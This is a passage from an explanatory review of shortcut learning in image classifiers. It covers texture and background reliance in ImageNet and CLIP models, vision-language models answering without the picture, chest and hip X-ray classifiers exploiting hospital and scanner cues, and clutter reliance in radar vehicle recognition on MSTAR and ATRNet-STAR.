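| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about four-fifths of its accuracy on images with much of the texture removed, but little more than a quarter on images cut into small tiles and shuffled. Shuffling preserves the texture within each tile, so a network that only counted fine surface patterns should have lost much less accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape. They also find that training can change this dependence, since a modern training recipe more than doubled the share of accuracy the same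 design kept after shuffling.

However, the treatments were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that loses a fifth of its accuracy when half the texture is removed might lose far more if all of it were. They acknowledge that their method weakens cues without eliminating them, and that the new edges between shuffled tiles may also disturb a network. The table is good evidence that the networks don't use only texture, but it can't show whether they rely more on texture or on shape.

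The two designs also measure different things. A conflict test shows which cue decides the answer when texture and shape disagree, while a suppression test shows how well the network does without one of them. Both results can therefore be true of one network. Suppose a network gives three points to the class that matches the texture and two to the class that matches the shape. The cat with elephant skin gets three points for "elephant" and two for "cat", so the network always follows the texture and appears on a conflict test not to use shape at all. With the texture removed, "cat" still has two points and "elephant" has none, so the network is right every time and appears on a suppression test not to rely on texture. The conflict test is the relevant one for a cow in a patterned blanket, and the suppression test for a cow in fog.

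The disagreement is also partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, though each bottle has a shape. The tiles in the finer shuffle are about 37 pixels wide, and contours within a tile could count as either local shape or texture. Neither study suggests that the older networks used the whole outline of an object as people do.

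Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests on networks trained for other kinds of image. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite photographs more on texture. A ploughed field has no characteristic outline, so texture may be the right feature to use there.

### Do larger models and more data help?

Most of the networks in these older experiments learned from ImageNet alone. Newer models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or more, which may include plenty of cows on beaches. In an early test of whether more data helps, Xiao and colleagues increased their training set sixteenfold, from a quarter of its usual size to four times that size. Accuracy rose, but the drop in accuracy from changing the background's class stayed almost the same. More accurate networks tended to have smaller drops, but they were also better at predicting the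 label from the background alone, so they had learned more about both objects and backgrounds.

OpenAI trained CLIP, the best-studied model of the newer kind, to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. To use it as a classifier, someone writes a sentence such as "a photo of a vulture" for each class, and CLIP picks the sentence that best fits the picture. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on Waterbirds, a set that shows the same birds against matching and conflicting backgrounds. CLIP correctly labelled 88.3% of waterbirds over water and 70.1% over land. For landbirds, it was correct on 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water. A variant trained on only 12 million pairs was less sensitive to the background, so CLIP's larger training set hadn't solved the problem.

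Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, used real photographs instead of composite images. They downloaded pictures of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they compared the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best and worst. They kept 45 animals with a clear difference, about 13,000 photographs in total. The model recognised polar bears 97.6% of the time on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, the figures were 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

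All 21 CLIP models in the main comparison did worse on the unusual backgrounds, by 9 to 30 points. Larger models lost less. Among models trained on the LAION-2B collection, a fairly small one dropped 20.0 points and the largest dropped 10.6. The quality of the data mattered much more than the amount. Training that small model on LAION-2B instead of the much smaller LAION-400M reduced its drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Training a medium-sized model on DataComp, a more carefully selected collection, instead of LAION-2B reduced its drop from 16.0 to 9.4 points, the smallest drop of any model.

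Wang and colleagues also report that classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP on these photographs. That comparison is weak because they selected photographs that one CLIP model got wrong, and such photographs will usually be harder for related models than for other kinds. The selection also inflates the 30-point drop, which was measured on the same model used to choose the photographs. But the selection doesn't explain why CLIP models of other sizes, trained on other collections, also did poorly.

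Another objection is that the unusual pictures differ from the usual ones in more than their background. A vulture in a tree may have its wings folded or leaves across its body. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that a fall in accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model relies on the background, and that high accuracy doesn't prove that it uses the animal. The paper instead offers a set of controlled variants of pictures and uses it to compare 18 versions of CLIP. The pasted birds in Waterbirds avoid this objection, but they look artificial. Since accuracy drops in both kinds of test, it is hard to attribute CLIP's errors entirely to leaves and folded wings.

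In more recent experiments by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP came closer to people than any other model. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP also resisted misleading visual cues better than simpler classifiers did, and that larger versions again did better. But this second study, which examined the model's internal components, also found more than 220 cases of failure, many of a kind that an ordinary photo classifier doesn't have. For example, CLIP confused the two meanings of "crane", and writing inside a picture could mislead it. Learning from captions gives a model some protection against misleading visual cues, but it also introduces these language-related weaknesses.

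### Answering questions about a missing picture

Words matter even more in vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. A model can get the answer from the question's phrasing, the choice of options or general knowledge. The obvious check is to ask the same question without the picture.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 200 questions about pictures that did not exist. On average, the leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions like those evaluators often use raised this to 90–100% for most models. In a hospital, a model could therefore give a diagnosis for a scan that failed to upload. When asked to interpret missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro reported disease more often than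 a normal result or the lack of an image.

Four models were then tested on six established benchmarks with the pictures removed. On average, they kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures. These ratios overstate the problem a little, because most of the questions were multiple choice and guessing gets some right. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the pictures and 43.8% without them. Guessing would score 20%, so the model kept 57% of its advantage over guessing without the pictures.

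Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the picture. This left 240 of the 1,042 microscopy questions, and GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them, which is worse than guessing. The cleaning helps to explain that low score, because it kept only questions that all three models had got wrong without the picture. It also removes questions that a model answered by luck, along with those that really can be answered without the picture. If three models picked at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

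*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how large the effect of luck can be. At least one of five newer models, including GPT-5.5, answered correctly without the picture on 46.1% of 4,751 questions. On multiple-choice questions the share was 61.0%, below the 69.9% that five random guessers would have reached. The accuracy gained from seeing the pictures is more informative, and it differs widely between benchmarks. The gain was 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions, and 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents.

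Other tests confirm that the result depends on how people wrote the questions. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, without seeing the diagrams. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task about volume whose layout was always the same, while removing the images lowered accuracy on some other tasks by up to 60 points. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes questions written to resist guessing. On the easiest of these, six models scored 40% to 69% with the picture but only 5% to 9% without it. So benchmark designers can prevent this shortcut, at least for the models they have tried.

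Withholding the picture shows that a model can answer from the words alone, but not that it ignores a picture when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from a single answer whether it came from the picture. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. They also propose comparing a model's answers with and without the picture, since answers that hardly change are unlikely to depend on it. Partial removal can also mislead. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA scored 94% on 300 yes-or-no questions with intact pictures and 78% after heavy masking. With no picture, it answered "no" to every question and scored 50%.

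The most telling evidence about held-out tests comes from an experiment on chest X-rays by Asadi and colleagues. They used a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the public questions from ReXVQA, the largest collection of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same collection, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with and outscored the average radiologist by more than ten points. Its explanations of scans it had never seen were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

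## What did classifiers of hospital scans learn instead of the disease?

The model in that last experiment never received the X-rays. A network that does receive them can also score well without detecting the disease, because an X-ray contains clues to the hospital, the machine and how staff positioned the patient.

Medical studies usually report a classifier's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rather than its accuracy, because a program that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time when 1% of patients have the disease. The AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

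### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network run by Indiana University. They trained one network on the Mount Sinai X-rays, one on the NIH X-rays and one on both, and used the Indiana X-rays only as an external test. The table gives each network's AUROC at each site.

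| Trained on | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at the NIH | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

Each of the first two networks did clearly worse at the other's hospital than at its own. At Indiana, their drops in performance were small enough to be due to chance, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop. Differences in labelling may also explain part of the gap between Mount Sinai and the NIH. Both hospitals' labels came from programs that read the radiologists' reports, and the Mount Sinai program labelled an X-ray as pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

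The third network scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH mixed together, far above its score at either hospital alone. Pooling the data helped at Indiana, where this network did better than the other two, but a developer who saw only the 0.931 would have expected too much from it.

### How the hospital predicts the disease

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia, or 91.5%, and 27,881 of the 138,648 without it, or 20.1%. Now draw one X-ray of each kind at random:

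- With probability 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731, the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, and the rule ranks them correctly.
- With probability 0.252, both are from the same hospital. The rule gives them equal scores, which counts as half right.
- With probability 0.017, the hospitals are the other way round, and the rule is wrong.

The AUROC is therefore 0.731 + 0.252/2, or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set, which had a slightly different mix of cases. A rule that uses no information about the lungs scored higher than either single-hospital network did on patients from its own hospital.

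The same arithmetic accounts for the 0.931. The rule is no better than guessing within one hospital, so the third network's within-hospital scores of 0.805 and 0.733 must come from something else in the pictures. But pairs from the same hospital make up only a quarter of all pairs. To reach 0.931 overall, the network must have been right on about 99% of the pairs that compare a Mount Sinai pneumonia case with an NIH X-ray without pneumonia.

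Zech and colleagues then tested whether a network could recognise the hospital. One trained to do so correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Another sorted 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays into those from inpatient wards and those from the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Heatmaps highlighted the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

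The evidence so far shows that a shortcut was available. To test whether a classifier would rely on it, Zech and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall share with pneumonia at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below gives the score of the hospital rule, calculated as above.

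| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Network, same two hospitals | Hospital rule alone | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.50 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.71 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.76 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.71 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.76 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the held-out score rose and the score at Indiana fell. The individual Indiana scores are imprecise because there were only 39 cases, but all four models trained on unbalanced sets did worse there than the one trained on the balanced set.

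In this study, the tests came first and provided most of the evidence. The heatmaps located one of the cues. The researchers found another by looking through the images, but only after the network had separated the departments perfectly. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital had stored the emergency images with the colours inverted, so air looked white.

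### COVID-19 scans from two sources

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Many had taken their positive and negative cases from different collections, so any difference between the collections would predict the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The second seemed less likely to have this problem because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain.

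They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), reports that the AUROC fell from 0.992 on the networks' own dataset to 0.76 on the other, and from 0.995 to 0.70 when the datasets were swapped. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their apparent skill in the first case and about 60% in the second. Nine other network designs, including some that earlier teams had built for COVID-19, also did much worse on the outside data.

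A fall like this could happen without a shortcut if the published X-rays showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only when a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap in performance remained. Simpler networks, which some researchers expected to be less prone to shortcuts, also had this gap.

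They turned to explanation only after that. To make heatmaps, they gradually changed a reference picture into each X-ray and added up how much each pixel moved the network's output along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-and-right tokens, arrows added by publishers, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm.

A second method trained one network to alter negative X-rays until another network could no longer tell them from positive ones, and a third to make the reverse change. Because the alterations can include anything that separates the two groups, this method can reveal cues that a heatmap of one classifier misses. The X-rays altered to look positive had cloudier lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also different tokens and different brightness at the borders. The original classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite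 label, so the alterations included most of what those classifiers used.

Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays by hand. In one pair, they exchanged the side tokens of a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative patient, enough to take a prediction from 0.1% to 99.9%, and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive patient. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds.

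The outside test revealed a problem, the heatmaps and generated images suggested causes, and the edits confirmed two of them. But the researchers already suspected shortcuts, because they had begun by noticing how the datasets were put together. Averaging the pictures in each dataset made the different tokens and borders visible, without a classifier.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested datasets directly. It used classifiers meant to pick up one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast, to see whether they could separate positive from negative cases. They could in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Even when these classifiers fail to separate the cases, a dataset may still contain shortcuts that they weren't built to detect.

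### Hip fractures and the scanner

Testing can also expose a shortcut without data from another hospital. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Each X-ray came with 19 other facts. Five were about the patient, such as age and whether there had been a recent fall, and 14 were about the hospital, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

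The scanner was the largest source of variation between the images, and a model could identify the scanner type with an AUROC of 1.00. All the other facts were also predictable to some degree. The AUROC for fracture was 0.78. A model that used only the hospital facts scored 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

To find out what the fracture classifier depended on, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set. They kept all 207 fracture X-rays and paired each with one X-ray without a fracture, choosing patients who were increasingly alike:

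| X-rays without a fracture matched on | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chosen at random) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient facts | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital facts | 0.52 |

Once the scans were matched on every factor, the classifier did no better than chance. If it had relied even partly on the fracture itself, it should still have beaten chance. Matching only on age and sex, the obvious precaution, would have suggested that nothing was wrong. The test worked because the hospital had recorded the relevant facts and the researchers thought to use them.

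The result does not apply to every fracture detector. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a network that Gale and colleagues had trained on emergency patients in Australia, and it scored 0.99 with and without matching. The Australian data had fewer recorded facts to match on, but the network also had better conditions for learning what a fracture looks like. It had twice as many training pictures and four times the fracture rate, and an earlier step cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution. The Mount Sinai model, by contrast, reduced each picture to ten numbers and was trained on only 572 X-rays with fractures.

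A classifier of this kind can mislead a doctor even when it predicts well. A radiologist who knows that the patient has fallen may add this to the network's score without realising that the score already reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues imitated this with a formula that treats the network's output and the patient facts as independent evidence. The formula scored 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss is small, and the formula only roughly approximates how a doctor would combine the evidence.

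### Beer, beans and knees

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which no X-ray should reveal. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection, and numbered more than 25,000, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The networks were right 73% of the time for beer and 63% for beans, according to ZME Science.

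The accuracies are hard to judge without knowing how many patients avoided each item, because always giving the more common answer might be nearly as accurate. The beer result is less absurd than it sounds, because the hip study showed that a network can estimate sex, age and body weight from an X-ray, all of which are related to drinking. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a release from the researchers' own institution, lists differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers among the cues. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers tried to remove such cues, the networks mostly learned others.

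Training a network to predict an implausible label is a useful check because nobody has to guess the cue in advance. If a network can predict from a knee scan whether a patient avoids beans, the scans contain information about the patients or the clinics that a network could also use in place of signs of disease. The check can't show whether a network trained to detect arthritis uses that information. The heatmaps didn't help in rejecting the bean result either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the predictions as coming with "spurious saliency maps" (heatmaps).

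### Does testing at another hospital catch the problem?

In 2018, Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked whether radiology networks still perform well on outside data. Some papers on new models now include such checks. *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis* (2025) trained a model on the same Osteoarthritis Initiative collection to predict which knees would get worse, then tested it on 274 cases from the Far Eastern Memorial Hospital. The AUROC fell from 0.808 to 0.709. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 74.1% to 71.2%, but the share of worsening knees that the model found fell from 91.8% to 72.2%. Hospitals also test commercial products. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2022) tested one on 948 emergency patients and measured an AUROC of 0.923, although the program also flagged about a third of the patients without the signs it was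 meant to detect.

These examples are too few to show that outside testing is routine. Reporting is sparse even in more demanding studies. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that only 7% of 41 randomised trials of machine learning reported details of performance errors.

An outside test can show that a classifier performs worse without showing why, so a developer may know to distrust the model but not what to repair. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 classifier's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The second set ran almost a year longer, to January 2022, so the disease, the patients and the equipment could all have changed. Neither this study nor the knee study traces its drop in performance to a shortcut.

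The more serious limit of outside tests is that some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, and DeGrave cites studies in which networks relied on these drains to detect collapsed lungs. Because hospitals everywhere use drains, such a network could pass repeated outside tests but would fail on the patients who need it most, those whose collapsed lung nobody has yet noticed.

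DeGrave and colleagues found hints of the same problem in COVID-19 classifiers. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well on outside data as on data from the training source. If either was related to COVID-19 in both datasets, part of the remaining 0.70 or 0.76 could also come from a shortcut. This part of their argument is weaker than the rest because it doesn't show that the classifiers relied on either cue. They did show that the classifiers relied on the position of the shoulders, which differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets. They concluded from this that explanation should be a condition for using such systems in hospitals.

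*SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns that shortcuts in a large pre-trained medical model can pass into every tool built on it. Newer checks therefore tend to examine the data or alter the images. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) blames shortcuts for much of the failure to produce clinically useful COVID-19 models, and screens datasets before training. *RoentMod* (2026) makes synthetic edits to chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts.

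DeGrave describes how an alteration of this kind showed that a skin-cancer detector with European approval relied partly on the violet ink surgeons use to mark the skin. The investigators photographed the same skin before and after applying the ink and compared the detector's outputs.

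## Do networks that recognise vehicles in radar images look at the vehicle?

Armed forces want to recognise vehicles in radar images as well as in photographs. A radar supplies its own illumination, so a network trained on radar images could not learn to tell whether the sun was out, as the network in the tank legend did. It could still learn to recognise the ground around the tanks.

Most of this work uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft or satellite sends microwave pulses down to one side and records the echoes. A computer combines the echoes from a stretch of the flight path as if one very long antenna had received them, which makes the image sharp enough to tell types of vehicle apart. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, point out that SAR works day and night, in almost any weather and at long range.

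The brightness of a pixel in a SAR image depends on how strongly that part of the scene reflected the radar pulses. In an image of a parked vehicle, the vehicle, called the target, appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where it blocked the pulses. The rest is clutter, the return from the ground and objects around the target. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, note that such images lack colour and complete outlines. A network therefore has little to learn from except the brightness and arrangement of the points, both of which are also present in clutter.

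### The MSTAR benchmark

The standard test is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection of radar images that the American military produced in the 1990s. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies on recognising targets in SAR images still use it. MSTAR shows ten vehicles from every side: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, two self-propelled guns, a bulldozer and a truck.

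In the usual protocol, a network trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° (the radar's angle below the horizontal) and is tested on 3,203 images taken at 15°. Networks now classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

The 2° difference in depression angle changes the images little. On level ground, a vehicle's shadow is as long as its height divided by the tangent of the depression angle, so a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow of 8.2 metres at 17° and 9.3 metres at 15°. The surroundings also hardly change, since Liu and colleagues report that most of the public images come from the same location. The protocol is therefore close to an ordinary held-out test.

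All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the echo. If each vehicle stood on its own patch of grass in both sets of images, a network could identify the vehicle by the grass. The details of the collection are not public, so nobody outside the project can check exactly how this came about.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces awareness of this problem to 2004, when Schumacher and Rosenbach reported that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. Schumacher and Schiller repeated the finding in 2005, and both papers warned against expecting MSTAR results to hold in real conditions. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network on clutter alone, and it labelled more than 40% of the images correctly, compared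 with the 10% expected from guessing.

In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing examined heatmaps of an ordinary network that was right 97.6% of the time. The heatmaps suggested that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. However, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) applied the same heatmap method and two others to another MSTAR network and concluded that clutter played no role. The two networks may have differed, as copies of a network often do, but heatmaps alone do not establish what a network relies on.

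### Hiding parts of the image from a trained network

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested which parts of the image a network relied on. They took a network trained on complete MSTAR images, blacked out one or two of the three regions in every test image, and counted how many images it classified correctly.

| Regions left visible | Accuracy |
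|---|---|
| All three | 98% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Target only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter did almost as much damage as hiding the vehicle. The network may have relied on both about equally, or it may have been confused by the large black areas, which it had never seen in an image before. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Heiligers and Huizing had reached 97.2% with images that showed only the target, so a vehicle on a black background carries enough information to identify it. The 34% in the table reflects how one trained network handled an unfamiliar kind of picture.

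Two results suggest that blacking out parts of the image itself affected the scores. Hiding the shadow reduced accuracy the least, and Belloni and colleagues suspect that this is partly because a shadow is already dark. They suggest filling the hidden areas with values that resemble clutter instead. The network also identified the truck 97% of the time when only the clutter was visible, possibly because it defaulted to "truck" in uncertain cases. The other nine vehicles averaged about 14% on clutter alone.

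One of the nine, the BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier, still scored 70% on clutter alone, which Belloni and colleagues attribute to background shared by the training and test images. In a gentler test, they lined up the vehicles and moved a small black square across the images. For the BTR-70 and the BRDM-2, a scout car, covering the vehicle hurt recognition less than covering its surroundings.

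Some of the clutter may also contain information about the vehicle itself. Pulses can bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, and these echoes appear outside the vehicle's outline. A network that uses them is not taking a shortcut, since the vehicle would produce them in any location.

### Dividing the credit between target, shadow and clutter

To get a single number for how much each region contributed, Li and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the target, the shadow and the clutter, and the winnings are the score the network gives to the correct vehicle. The researchers removed a region by replacing it with faint random noise. A region's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score, over every order in which the three regions could be added.

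Suppose the score is 0 with nothing visible, 3 with only the clutter, 4 with only the target and 1 with only the shadow. It is 9 with clutter and target, 4 with clutter and shadow, 6 with target and shadow, and 12 with everything. The three regions can join in six orders:

- In two orders the clutter comes first and adds 3.
- In two orders it comes last and adds 6.
- In one order it joins the target and adds 5.
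- In one order it joins the shadow and adds 3.

The average is 26/6, or about 4.3, which is 36% of the total.

Li and colleagues calculated these shares for eight networks on MSTAR. The clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of the networks it was larger than the target's. ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the largest clutter share and the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a developer choosing among the eight by accuracy would have picked the network that used the clutter most.

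The researchers also looked for what in the clutter the networks were using as a cue. For each image they calculated the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the target with that of the clutter. Each type of vehicle had its own typical ratio, which was similar in the training and test images. When they rescaled the clutter so that the ratio no longer depended on the vehicle, the clutter's share in the networks' decisions fell, so brightness was one of the cues. Networks with many parameters still used the clutter, probably through its texture, which the rescaling had not changed.

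The Shapley shares have the same weakness as Belloni's table, because an image with a region replaced by noise is also unfamiliar to the network. An image with rescaled clutter still looks like a radar image, so the drop in the clutter's share is better evidence than the shares themselves.

### Training on the background alone

Shaya avoided unfamiliar input by training a separate network for each kind of partial image and testing it on images of the same kind. Each network was a ConvNeXt-Small pretrained on ordinary photographs, and each figure is an average over three training runs. To remove the vehicle, Shaya blacked out a square around it, using the same size of square in every image so that the outline could not reveal the vehicle's size. On MSTAR the square measured 96 by 96 pixels, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of clutter around the edge of a 128-pixel image.

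Shaya ran the same experiment on ATRNet-STAR, the collection that Liu and colleagues built to replace MSTAR. It contains images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken by a drone in five settings: a city, a factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil. Liu and colleagues placed the vehicles off-centre in the images to make recognition harder. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

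| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Vehicle blacked out | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Only a square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Only the position of the square | not tested | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

A network identified almost three-quarters of the vehicles in MSTAR even though a black square hid the vehicle in every image it saw. Shrinking the square from 96 to 64 pixels raised the figure only to 74.9%, so the cue is spread across the ground and isn't concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network without pretraining scored 39.9% when only the outermost 8 pixels of each image were visible.

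The newer collection has the same problem, although its vehicles stood in several settings. Its official 40-class test may explain part of this, because it splits the images at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. It does so even though Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, which a random split would put in both sets. The network given images with the vehicle blacked out may therefore have recognised the particular spot where a vehicle stood.

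These results show that a shortcut is available in both collections, but not that a network uses it when the vehicle is visible. The networks given only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings did nearly as well as those given whole images. The networks given only the ground scored much lower, so a network that reaches 99.1% on whole images probably uses the vehicle for at least some of them. That score doesn't show how much the network also uses the ground.

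### Moving the vehicles to new scenes

ATRNet-STAR's scene-change test gives better evidence of reliance. A network trains on vehicles in the two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, and is then tested on vehicles in the city, the factory and the woodland. Liu and colleagues suspected that interference from the background made this test so hard. Shaya checked this suspicion by repeating the test with partial images.

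| What the network saw | Held-out images from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle blacked out | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only a square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding the surroundings raised accuracy on new scenes by 8 points, and it helped in each of the three settings. On the familiar scenes it lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so the wrong network would again have scored higher on a held-out test. If the network had not been using the surroundings, removing them should have made little difference.

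The comparison still does not isolate a shortcut, because it involves two separately trained networks. Buildings and trees also return bright echoes that never appeared in training, and these could disrupt the predictions of a network that had not learned to associate any type of ground with any vehicle. To distinguish this from a shortcut, researchers need to test one trained network on the same vehicle against different ground, as Xiao and colleagues did with photographs. Shaya cites an experiment of this kind on MSTAR by Geng and colleagues, in which accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when they swapped the clutter in the test images. Together with the gain on new scenes, this makes it likely that networks trained on whole radar images rely on the ground.

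How much the networks rely on the background is less clear. The visible square measures 80 by 80 pixels, while the typical box around a vehicle is only 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the image meant to show only the vehicle is still shadow and ground. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf had made a similar complaint about MSTAR studies, which crop the images to different sizes and leave different amounts of background. With a tighter square, the gain on new scenes might have been larger.

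However, background accounts for only a small part of the failure that Shaya measured. Accuracy on whole images fell by 74 points between the familiar scenes and the new ones, and it still fell by 64 with the surroundings hidden. In the new scenes, trees and building shadows partly hide some vehicles. The viewing directions also differ, because the drone imaged the city vehicles every 5° around the circle and the vehicles in the training scenes every 30°. Direction is probably not the main cause, since the factory images were also taken every 30° and accuracy there was about the same as in the city.

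### Does learning from radar images help?

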